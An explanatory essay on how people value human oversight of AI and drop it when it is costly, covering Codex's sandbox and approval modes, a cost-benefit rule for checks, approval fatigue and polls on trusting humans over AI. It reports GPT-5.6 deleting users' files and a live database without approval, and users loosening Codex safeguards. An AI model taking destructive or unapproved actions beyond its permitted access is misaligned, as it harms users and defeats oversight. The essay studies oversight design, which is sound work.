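# People's stated preference for human judgment over AI, and what happens to it when AI is more convenient

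## What does keeping a human in the loop mean, and what does it cost?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor what an AI system does and can approve, correct or overrule it. Most people say they would rather trust a human than an AI system, and that a person should check what AI does. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But checking takes somebody's time, and the work often stops until it is done. People who say they want oversight may therefore act differently once it takes up their own time or delays their work.

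Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in January 2026 that he had resolved not to give Codex, his company's AI agent for programming, full access to his computer. (An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser.) He gave in after about two hours because, in his words, "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reports that he told developers he expected other users were doing the same, and that this worried him. He said that because agents are powerful and convenient, and their failures may be catastrophic but are very rare, people will slide into an attitude of "YOLO and hopefully it'll be okay" ("you only live once"). He feared that society would "sleepwalk" into trusting complex models before anyone had built the security infrastructure to contain them.

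He told the story again at a Cisco conference in February, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026) reports the same two hours. Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*, an automatic transcript of the talk, adds that Altman had ruled out giving Codex full control "without checking what it was doing". It also adds that other people later persuaded him not to run it that way, so he now keeps two laptops until he works out a better arrangement. This is one man's anecdote, and he sells the product, so he benefits from making it sound too useful to supervise. Still, few users can have known more about the risks than he did.

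### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. If the person does nothing, the work stops. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself and continues unless the person watching it intervenes.

Not everyone keeps to these meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which people take an active part in a system's operation, even labelling its data. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, stay closer to the strict sense and take their examples from clinical trials. A researcher is in the loop when an AI system selects candidates for a trial and the researcher checks each patient's medical history before confirming the selection. A person is on the loop when a system processes reports of non-serious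 side effects by itself and passes on to that person only the cases it cannot handle, such as those where the seriousness is in doubt. Kandikatla and Radeljić would keep humans in the loop where the risk is medium or high and on the loop where it is low. They use "human in command" for people who keep the final authority over a system and its objectives.

Codex mixes the two arrangements. In its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the agent may read files, edit inside a designated folder and run local commands within that boundary, called a sandbox. Anything beyond it needs the user's approval. The user is therefore on the loop inside the sandbox and in the loop at its edge. Full Access mode, the one Altman switched to, removes the boundary, so the user is at most on the loop, and only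 while she is watching.

Altman's resolution was a stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. His switch to full access was a revealed preference, which is what people's choices show they want when the options have real drawbacks. The revealed preference is not necessarily the truer one, because people choose with the knowledge they have at the time and among the options in front of them. Altman changed his arrangement again after others argued with him.

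### What a check costs

The oversight cost of a check consists of time, money and lost output. The reviewer spends time reading, understanding and deciding. The money covers wages or fees, plus the employer's spending on training and tools for reviewers. Output is lost when the system has to wait for the check or the reviewer has to leave other work.

For users of AI agents, lost output may well be the largest drawback of keeping a human in the loop. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex's default restrictions often make long background sessions impossible. An agent that could have worked through the night stops at eleven o'clock with a question and waits until morning. The question is often trivial, such as whether the agent may contact google.com. In medicine, the delay can be more serious. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who favour human review, concede that it can hold up urgent decisions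 in an emergency.

Trębacz and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, give an illustrative count from its staff's use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 did not. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted a person. OpenAI instead sent them to an automated reviewer, an AI system that approves or blocks another AI system's actions, and it blocked 7. If a person would have blocked the same 7, they would have answered about 100 prompts for every action stopped. Trębacz and colleagues were introducing a product that removes these prompts, so they had a reason to emphasize the interruptions, and they warn that the ratios vary with the task and the settings. Still, the count shows why an ordinary user might come to feel that nearly every interruption is unnecessary.

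### When a check pays for itself

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the AI system has made an error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the check. The check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The right side includes all three parts of the oversight cost and the cost of false alarms, when a reviewer blocks something that was fine.

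To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes an error in one action out of 200, the reviewer catches half of the errors, an uncaught error costs $1,000, and a check costs $1, which is about a minute of work at $60 an hour. Each check prevents an average loss of 1/200 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $2.50, so it is worth the $1. If the agent improves to one error in 2,000 actions, the same check prevents an average loss of 25 cents and is no longer worth the $1. With these values of d, L and c, the check breaks even at one error in 500 actions.

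Better AI makes each check seem less worthwhile, even though the reviewer in the example is as careful as before. If an agent errs only once in 2,000 actions and can do no more than $1,000 of damage, a person is right to stop checking every action. But the possible loss, L, rarely stays the same, because people give a reliable agent more to do and access to more things. If L rises to $10,000, the check on the better agent is worth $2.50 again. Altman took a low p as a reason to raise L when he gave the agent his whole computer after seeing it behave reasonably.

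A tired reviewer catches fewer errors, which lowers d. In the example with one error in 200, a reviewer who catches one error in ten rather than one in two makes the check worth 50 cents, half of what it costs. Mitchell and colleagues describe this happening with AI agents. Users approve one permission prompt (a request the agent shows before it takes an action) after another until they no longer look closely at what they are approving, which is called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also wears down the skills a reviewer needs. If so, d falls over years as well as over an afternoon, though it would take experiments to find out how far. But a tired reviewer may also spend less time on each check. Someone who clicks "approve" in a second, without reading, uses less than two cents of time at $60 an hour. If that click catches even one error in a hundred,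 it prevents an average loss of five cents, so the check is still worth more than it costs. A check that lets 99 errors in 100 through can therefore stay in use for a long time.

Under this rule, the decision also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose that only $300 of the $1,000 loss falls on the person who decides whether to check, and the rest falls on customers whose data the agent has leaked. That person compares an expected saving of 75 cents with the $1 cost of the check and skips it, even though the expected saving for everyone together is $2.50. Someone who bears only part of the loss will check less than is best for society, and a firm whose rivals have dropped the check has a further reason to drop its own.

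Human review may be worthwhile for some actions and not for others. Someone who can tell risky actions from routine ones can check the risky ones and let the rest pass, and Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly recommend matching the form of oversight to the level of risk. A sandbox boundary sorts actions only crudely, since it blocks harmless network requests as well as dangerous ones.

### Losses too rare to notice

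So far L has been a single figure, but real errors range from a misnamed file to the loss of a company's records, and the calculation has to include all of them. Suppose the improved agent, for which the check was worth 25 cents, also destroys something worth $1 million once in 100,000 actions. With d still at one half, the check now prevents another $5 of loss on average, which easily justifies its cost. Yet somebody who has watched this agent take 10,000 actions has about a 90 percent chance of never having seen this error, and if she estimates the risk from experience, as most people do, she will then put it at zero.

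She could not easily do better. If the disaster happens once in ten million actions instead, the extra value of the check is five cents, and no user can tell the two cases apart from their own experience. An agent's good record also covers only the versions already used, and the next version may behave differently.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-5.6, running in Codex with full access and no sandbox, deleted users' files in what the company called "a handful" of cases. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and wiped the home directory by mistake. The Romanian news outlet Mediafax, in *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, names two of the people affected. Matt Shumer, a technology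 investor, said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost the live database of a working product. Lemos had earlier defended the model in an internal discussion and blamed the first case on the user's settings. Mediafax also reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 showed seriously unwanted behaviour more often than GPT-5.5 in test simulations. That category includes deleting data without approval.

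In default mode, a deletion outside the designated folder would have needed approval. The user might not have caught it, though, since a command to set up a temporary folder looks harmless. A person can also reduce L without checking anything, by keeping backups or using a separate computer with little on it, which is presumably why Altman has a second laptop.

### What can give way

When people say that human oversight is eroding, they may mean that people no longer choose a human over an AI, that the human overseeing the AI has stopped paying attention, or that nobody enforces the rule requiring a human to be involved. These can happen separately, and they have different causes.

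Customers, patients and anyone else who could have a person do a job decide whether to choose a human over an AI. Their choice depends mostly on how much slower or more expensive the person is, and on how much better they expect the person to do it. Someone who picks the AI may be content with the result, and may be right to be.

A reviewer can stop paying attention while still sitting at her desk and approving each prompt as it arrives. Of the four quantities, only d has clearly changed, and it does not appear in any log, because the entry for an approval is the same whether she read carefully or approved by reflex. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person in the loop takes the blame for the machine's failure.

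A rule that a human must be there, whether a statute, a company's policy or a private resolution like Altman's, obliges people to check even when they think checking isn't worth the effort. Such a rule is useful when the person deciding whether to check bears only part of the loss, or when the worst losses are too rare for anyone to have seen. People can abolish the rule, or keep it but make it ineffective. Trębacz and colleagues found both among users frustrated with Codex's prompts. Some abolish the rule by switching to Full Access. Others write standing permissions so broad that little remains to approve. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language in which an agent can do nearly anything, and one configuration file gave Codex permanent permission to start another Codex session with the safeguards off. Trębacz and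 colleagues also describe users who keep the prompts but approve commands they do not understand, out of fatigue or lack of expertise.

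## What do people say about trusting humans over AI?

Most American adults have used AI, but very few would let it make important decisions about people by itself. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Seventy-two percent had used at least one major AI tool. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent wanted AI to have no part in it. More people would let AI assist without making the final decision than would let it decide alone, with 34 percent accepting this for hiring and 26 percent for parole. The researchers filled quotas online instead of drawing a random sample, so the figures may be inaccurate, but hardly by enough to hide majority support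 for unsupervised AI decisions.

### Who should decide and who should check

Many people want a human involved even when the AI is more accurate. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 US adults conducted in March, asked respondents to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent would still want to rely on both, 14 percent on the human alone and 3 percent on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. But people who chose both may simply want the most accurate result, since two readers who make different mistakes can catch more between them than the better one catches alone. A desire for accuracy is a harder way to explain the 14 percent who would rely on the human alone.

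The largest international survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Employees chose among five ways of dividing control over managerial decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay. Forty-five percent preferred a split of 75 percent human and 25 percent AI, 29 percent preferred an even split, and 14 percent wanted humans alone. The other 12 percent would give AI most or all of the control. It is unclear what arrangement people had in mind, though, because "75 percent human" could mean a manager who approves every decision (in the loop), a manager who watches and sometimes intervenes (on the loop), or a manager who decides alone after reading the AI's advice.

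In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 84 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it allowed a human to correct, override or challenge its output. But the survey asked about eight safeguards, and all of them had broad support. The right to opt out of having one's data used got 86 percent, staff training got 84, and the least popular, assurance by an independent third party, got 74. Respondents didn't have to give anything up in exchange for a safeguard, so their answers can't show how much they would give up for human override in particular.

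### How stakes and wording change the answers

Confidence in AI varies by field. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) reports a survey by Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones in which 79 percent of Americans had at least some confidence in advice from financial advisers, and fewer than a third had at least some confidence in advice from AI. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, 32 percent trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal to make unbiased decisions, and 23 percent trusted it that much to make ethical ones.

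People also use AI tools that they rate below professionals. About 20 percent of respondents to the Gallup and Edward Jones survey had recently used AI for financial advice. Pew Research Center (2026) found that people who get health information from chatbots are more likely to call them convenient than accurate.

Most Americans want humans to control decisions to kill, but how many depends on the wording of the question. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, reports that 79 percent want a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an advocacy group for AI safeguards, asked the same 2,200 adults two versions of the question in March. Seventy-five percent agreed that such decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment",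 but when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide by themselves to take a life, only 57 percent said no, and 29 percent said yes. Since 75 and 29 add up to more than 100, at least 4 percent must have supported both human judgment and weapons that decide alone. Some may have had exceptions in mind, such as shooting back at an incoming attack, and others may just have agreed with whatever statement they heard, as survey respondents often do.

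Wording matters at least as much for general trust. In November 2025 the research organization NORC asked 1,090 adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 50 percent had some trust or a lot. In a Quinnipiac poll four months later, only 21 percent said they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. The figures differ largely because NORC's 50 percent includes the 45 percent who answered "some trust", whereas Quinnipiac's 21 percent leaves out the 49 percent who answered "only some of the time". Including them would bring Quinnipiac's figure to 70 percent. Somebody who thinks that AI is often right and sometimes wrong could be counted as trusting AI or not, so a headline about how many people "trust AI" means little without the answer options.

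### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that simple statistical rules often predict outcomes more accurately than individual experts do, and that experts resist using them. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that does at least as well. The term comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who in 2015 asked people to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. One possible explanation is that people expect humans, but not machines, to learn from their mistakes.

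Some of the clearest cases come from medicine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites a 2006 experiment in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found people reluctant to use medical AI even when it performed as well as a doctor. They traced much of this reluctance to a fear that the AI would miss what was unusual about a patient. The reluctance faded when the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision, an arrangement most of Quinnipiac's respondents also seem to want.

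Logg and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiments. Participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's future popularity, and could revise their estimates after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people, an effect Logg and colleagues called algorithm appreciation. The effect was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, and among professional forecasters, who lost accuracy by discounting good advice.

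The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways. Guessing a weight is an impersonal task with a right answer, while an operation is personal and hard to undo. People's preference also depends on whose decision it is. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes research in which people preferred human advice for their own decisions. The preference was weaker when the matter felt remote from them, and they showed no significant preference when they rated advice as bystanders. Seeing an algorithm fail can also affect people's preference, but it doesn't always. Logg and colleagues cite a 1998 study of logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human, even after the system had made errors.

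Some of the preference for humans depends on who people think gave the advice, not on its quality. Knowledge at Wharton describes a test in which ethics experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 69 MBA students and 100 online participants rated answers to ethical questions without knowing who or what had written them. All three groups rated the answers highly, and those who saw both kinds could not tell the AI's from the human's. This suggests that many of YouGov's respondents would accept AI advice if nobody told them where it came from. It doesn't prove them wrong, because judging a paragraph of advice is different from letting AI make an ethical decision. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports an experiment in which 1,502 US adults trusted a human nurse more than an AI, but were swayed most by whether the advice seemed intuitive. That is a poor safeguard, since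 wrong advice can seem intuitive too.

### When people prefer the AI adviser

Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago. When the human and the AI were described as comparably competent, most people preferred the human adviser and were willing to pay more for one. That preference reversed when the problem was embarrassing or when the AI seemed more competent.

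In one experiment, 965 participants imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that it came from unavoidable medical bills, others that it came from frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human unless the cause was embarrassing. Another experiment, with 744 participants, varied how embarrassing the situation was and how competent the human and AI advisers were. People preferred the AI if the situation was shameful enough (having overstated their qualifications, for instance) or if the AI was skilled enough, even if only one of these was true.

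These choices were about imaginary problems. In the remaining experiment, people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own and earned more for disclosing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33 percent of the time when writing to a human and 15 percent when writing to an AI, so fear of judgment seems to affect what people do as well as what they say they would do.

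According to So, Sussman and Yang, people weigh an adviser's competence against the risk of being judged. An AI adviser loses its appeal, as So points out, if the client worries that a human will eventually see what she disclosed. Anyone who checks the AI's advice on her debts will usually have to read about them, so human oversight is a drawback for this client even if it is free and instant.

### What a better AI could change

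If people prefer humans because they think humans do the job better, the preference should weaken as AI improves, and it has slowly begun to. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Americans still think AI does worse than people on every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. But the share who think so fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now rate AI about equal to people, not better. The share hardly changed for hiring recommendations.

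Hiring may differ because people want the decision to be accurate and also want someone to be accountable for it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 82 percent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it were clear who was accountable when something went wrong. HKS Student Policy Review's *The silent algorithm* argues that public officials may rely on an algorithm's output without understanding it, while the people affected don't know whether AI shaped the decision or whom to hold responsible. A more accurate AI would make fewer errors, but it wouldn't settle who is accountable for the rest. A legislature could settle that by making the agency or company liable, whereas putting a human in the loop may only provide someone to blame.

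The chance to appeal is similar. An applicant wrongly denied a loan needs to know that AI was involved and to reach somebody who can reverse the decision, however rare such errors are. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. Offering appeals could cost much less than having a human approve every decision beforehand.

A better AI could partly meet people's wish to be understood. The patients in Longoni and colleagues' experiments feared that a machine would overlook what was particular about them, and a system that took in more of a patient's history and explained how it had used it might ease that fear. AI systems can also, according to So, grasp a narrow problem and miss the broader context, a fault that engineers can work on. But some patients want the attention of another human being for its own sake, which a more accurate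 AI can't give them.

### Wanting oversight and skipping it

Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees who use AI how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Sixty-six percent had done so at least once (24 percent rarely, and 42 percent sometimes or more often). Among students, the total was 76 percent. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported that over a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week.

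People can favour human override and skip their own checks without contradicting themselves. The 84 percent who favour override are a share of all respondents, while the 66 percent who have skipped checks are a share of employees who use AI. The questions also concern different situations. Somebody can reasonably want a bank to have staff who overrule its AI and still paste an AI-written paragraph into an email without checking it. It is easier to favour checks that somebody else, such as the bank's staff, carries out. Skipping a check can also be sensible when little is at stake. Still, 56 percent of the employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, so some of the skipped checks were probably worth doing.

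These are all self-reports. Gillespie and colleagues kept the survey anonymous, but they warn that it may still understate careless use, because people dislike admitting to it. The same bias probably inflates support for oversight, which sounds responsible and is easy to endorse in a questionnaire. If so, the gap between what people say and what they do is wider than it appears in the survey. People may also forget the checks they skipped, and "evaluating" can mean anything from a glance to an hour's research. The survey is also getting old. It ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), before most people had any experience of AI agents.

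Gillespie and colleagues had asked some of the same questions in 17 of the countries in 2022. By 2024, the share of employees there who used AI at work had risen from 54 to 67 percent, while the share of people who said safeguards would make them trust AI more had risen from 72 to 80 percent. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. This may be because people skip their own checks when they are short of time, though careless use could also create problems that add to the strain.

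## What do people choose when the human is slower or costs more?

People who tell a pollster they prefer a human probably picture one who can help them now at no extra charge. Researchers have tested how strong this preference is by making the human slower or more expensive. In some experiments they only described the wait or the extra charge, and in others people really had to wait or give up money.

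### When the algorithm is cheaper or faster

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked 3,971 Americans to imagine one of four decisions about themselves: whether they would win a coffee shop's gift card, get a bank loan, enter a clinical trial or have to pay a traffic fine. They recruited the respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each respondent to a human decision-maker or an algorithm, explained how the two compared, and let the respondent switch. The survey predates ChatGPT, so "algorithm" meant a specialized program, not a chatbot.

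When the human and the algorithm were equal in price and speed and respondents didn't know how accurate either was, 65 percent chose the human. Choices changed a good deal when the algorithm had an advantage. A price advantage could be a fine of $200 instead of $300, or a gift card worth $15 instead of $5. The figures below are averages over all the error rates that respondents saw.

| Algorithm's advantage | Chose the algorithm | Chose the human |
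|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 62% |
| Faster | 47% | 53% |
| Cheaper | 57% | 43% |
| Cheaper and faster | 66% | 34% |

A faster decision therefore moved about 9 people in 100 to the algorithm, a lower price about 19, and the two together 28. Over the whole survey, 52.2 percent chose the algorithm, and Bambauer and Risch conclude that consumers prefer algorithms in a range of everyday situations. However, the algorithm was cheaper in half of the cases and faster in half, while the human was never cheaper or faster. With a different mix of offers, most of the same people could have chosen the human.

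Accuracy also mattered, with at least 74 percent choosing the more accurate option when either the human or the algorithm made many errors and the other made few. Only 17 percent chose an error-prone algorithm over an accurate human at equal prices, but 34 percent did when the algorithm was cheaper. Bambauer and Risch describe these people as gambling with accuracy for a larger payoff. For the gift card, at least, it was a good gamble. The algorithm's card was worth three times as much, so a customer did better on average with the algorithm unless its errors cut her chance of winning to less than a third of what it would have been with the human.

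Respondents chose the human slightly more often when more was at stake. Fifty-six percent wanted a human to decide on the traffic fine, compared with 44 percent for the gift card. The bank loan was an exception. Only 42 percent chose the human, perhaps because people see loan decisions as calculation.

These respondents had nothing to gain or lose by their choice, and people who earn money from online tasks may be unusually comfortable with algorithms. Still, when Bambauer and Risch rejected the responses of people who failed an attention check, more than twenty of those people wrote to ask a human to overrule the software.

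### Waiting for customer service

Lorikeet's *Consumer Attitudes Toward AI Customer Support* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,083 people in the United States and seven European countries. Lorikeet sells AI customer support, so it has an interest in the result. When asked whether they preferred human or AI support, 68 percent of people said human, 7 percent said AI, and 25 percent had no preference. When asked whether they would rather wait for a human or get help from AI right now, 44 percent chose AI.

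Lorikeet presents this as a sixfold increase, but only the second question mentioned a wait for the human, so only there did people with no preference have a reason to pick the AI. According to Lorikeet, 24 of the 37 extra percentage points came from people who had preferred a human, so the other 13 must have come from people with no preference. Only about a third of those who preferred a human (24 of 68 points) switched to the AI to avoid waiting. It is also unclear how long a wait they had in mind, because Lorikeet's summary includes a 15-minute wait in the question, while the wording printed above the results gives no length.

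The AI in the question also gives "help", which real chatbots often fail to do. For *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people about a recent customer service experience. More than three quarters of those who had used a chatbot reached it within a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who had dealt with a person. But chatbots resolved only 34 to 42 percent of requests, while human agents resolved 79 to 87 percent.

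Whether the bot is worth trying depends on how often it succeeds. Let b be the time the bot takes, p the chance that it solves the problem, and h the time it takes to wait for a person and be served. If the bot fails, the customer still has to go through h. Trying the bot first takes b + (1 − p) × h on average, which is less than h whenever

b < p × h

If the bot solves 40% of problems, roughly what the 400 customers reported, and a person takes 15 minutes including the wait, trying the bot first saves time on average as long as the bot takes less than 6 minutes. This assumes that the person always solves the problem, and that customers who try the bot first wait no longer for a person than anyone else.

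Kagan and colleagues then tested whether people follow this rule when they actually have to wait. In their first experiment, 597 participants each made 33 choices between a channel that guaranteed service after a wait and one that served them immediately but might fail and send them to a second stage. The total wait averaged 40 seconds for some participants and 80 for the rest. Participants had to sit through three of their choices, picked at random, before they could collect a fixed payment and leave, so a bad choice meant a longer wait.

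Participants in Kagan and colleagues' experiments used the bot, which was available immediately, more when it was faster or more reliable, but less than they would have if they only wanted to save time. Dislike of the bot explains little of this gap. In two preliminary tests where the human and the bot had identical speed, reliability and procedure, about half of participants chose the human (56 of 113 in one test and 49 of 100 in the other).

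The two-stage process put people off more than the "chatbot" label did. Some participants saw no mention of humans or bots and knew that the second channel would take them through two stages. They chose it in about 4.4 of every 11 decisions, although choosing it in 5.5 would have saved the most time. Participants avoided it more when they didn't know whether they would need the second stage. Calling the channels "live agent" and "chatbot" lowered use of the bot by at most another 10 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant only with the longer waits.

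So a customer who presses zero for a person may just want to avoid explaining her problem twice, rather than dislike machines. A bot that nearly always succeeded would remove that reason for preferring a human. But the main experiment probably understates people's dislike of bots, because its "live agent" was simulated. When research assistants answered participants in a real chat, people avoided the bot somewhat more. People's behavior when the wait is about a minute is also a poor guide to their behavior after half an hour on hold.

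Some participants also seem to have chosen the slower channel by mistake because they misjudged the times. When Kagan and colleagues displayed the average total time for each channel, use of the bot rose by up to 20 points for the longer waits.

### Paying for control and for a human author

Choosing an AI often means giving up the final say. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) separated the two. They asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each had an expected return of 3 or 21 percent, and either needed the participant's approval before moving the money or moved it automatically.

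People had no significant preference between the human and the algorithm. The investment's return explained 20 to 26 percent of the variation in their choices, and who had the final say explained 1 to 2 percent. In a second experiment, 210 people received a real £1 to invest, and who had the final say had no detectable effect. That is weak evidence that people don't care about control, because few would bother to supervise a £1 investment. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect an effect as slight as the one in the first experiment, which used imaginary money.

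Control mattered much more in a third experiment, in which 210 people imagined a human or an algorithm choosing a romantic date for them. Who had the final say explained 13 to 15 percent of the variation, more than the accuracy of the match (8 to 10 percent), even though the two accuracy levels, 75 and 95 percent, were far apart. This may be because the accuracy of a match is harder to interpret than a return on investment, and most people would want to see the candidate before deciding. Participants also slightly preferred the human matchmaker.

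Some people say they would pay for creative work to be done by a human. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that it came from AI. To read the rest, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of work copying out text. A random draw then set the required amount, and only participants who had offered at least that much gave it and read the ending, so it was in their interest to state their true limit.

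Participants who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who thought a human had, especially on authenticity. But the two groups spent about the same time reading, and their average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work, both well within chance. Afterwards, 37 percent of participants said they valued human writing more and would pay extra for it. Even among them, those who believed a human had written their story offered no more than those who knew AI had.

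This comes closer than the other experiments to showing a real inconsistency, since people said authorship would change what they paid and it did not. But no participant had to choose between a human's story and an AI's at different prices. By the middle of a story, many readers just want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, and they might choose differently in a bookshop. Abel and Johnson also point out that some buyers pay a premium for handmade goods that work no better than machine-made ones. Human writing could likewise survive as a more expensive product for a minority.

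### Where people hold out for a person

People seem most willing to wait for a human when they want sympathy. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies to their own emotional experiences. AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Participants also consistently chose a human over AI when they wanted emotional engagement.

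Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, a press text from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes participants who would wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot could answer at once. The magazine Nautilus reports that 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years. That figure is hard to take literally, because a person upset about something this week will hardly need a reply about it in two years. She is probably expressing how little she wants a reply from a machine. Days or weeks are easier to believe, and are still far longer than customers say they will wait on hold.

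Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found the same preference when the human's reply was rated worse. In the first of their four studies, 152 participants imagined painful events, such as the death of a parent, and after each one drew a reply from either a human deck or an AI deck, both accurately labeled. Participants chose the human deck more often but rated the AI's replies higher. The pattern held when better writers, including trained crisis responders, replaced the students who had written the first set of human replies.

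By their own ratings, participants gave up some quality to hear from a person. They may have given up less than the ratings suggest, because they rated only the replies they had chosen, and people who like AI's sympathy chose it more often. The human reply came as quickly as the AI's, so the experiment doesn't show how long participants would have waited for a person.

People value sympathy partly because someone took the trouble to offer it, whereas a refund is worth the same whoever approves it. They would still have this reason to want a human even if an AI wrote better replies. Something similar may apply to advice, since most participants in So, Sussman and Yang's experiments would pay more for a human adviser than for an equally competent AI.

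### Robotaxis

Passengers in a growing number of American cities can now order a car with or without a driver. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, described in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71 percent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car. Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 percent uneasy.

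Meanwhile, Waymo's paid robotaxi rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, across ten cities, according to the company's own figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, its highest monthly total in the state, according to state regulator data in Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

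The people who ride in driverless cars and the people who say they are afraid of them are mostly different people, so ridership doesn't show that people ignore their stated fears. Only 5 percent of respondents to a Pew Research Center survey had ridden in a driverless car, while 23 percent said they would be at least somewhat comfortable in one. That is about 60 million American adults, enough to fill Waymo's cars for years even if nobody who is afraid changes their mind.

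Riding in a robotaxi may also make people less afraid. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of those who had ridden were very or extremely comfortable with the idea, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports a Cox Automotive survey in which 83 percent of riders thought better of the technology afterwards. Among people who had never ridden, 61 percent were uncomfortable without a human driver. But people who already felt comfortable were presumably the first to try a robotaxi, so the improvement among them doesn't show how a frightened person would react to a first ride. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after riding to find out.

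Cox's sample may also be unusual. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18 percent of respondents said they had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's 5 percent. Eighteen percent of American adults is about 48 million people. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would need almost two years to carry that many, even if nobody rode twice. Other companies run robotaxis too, but Pew's figure is much easier to believe.

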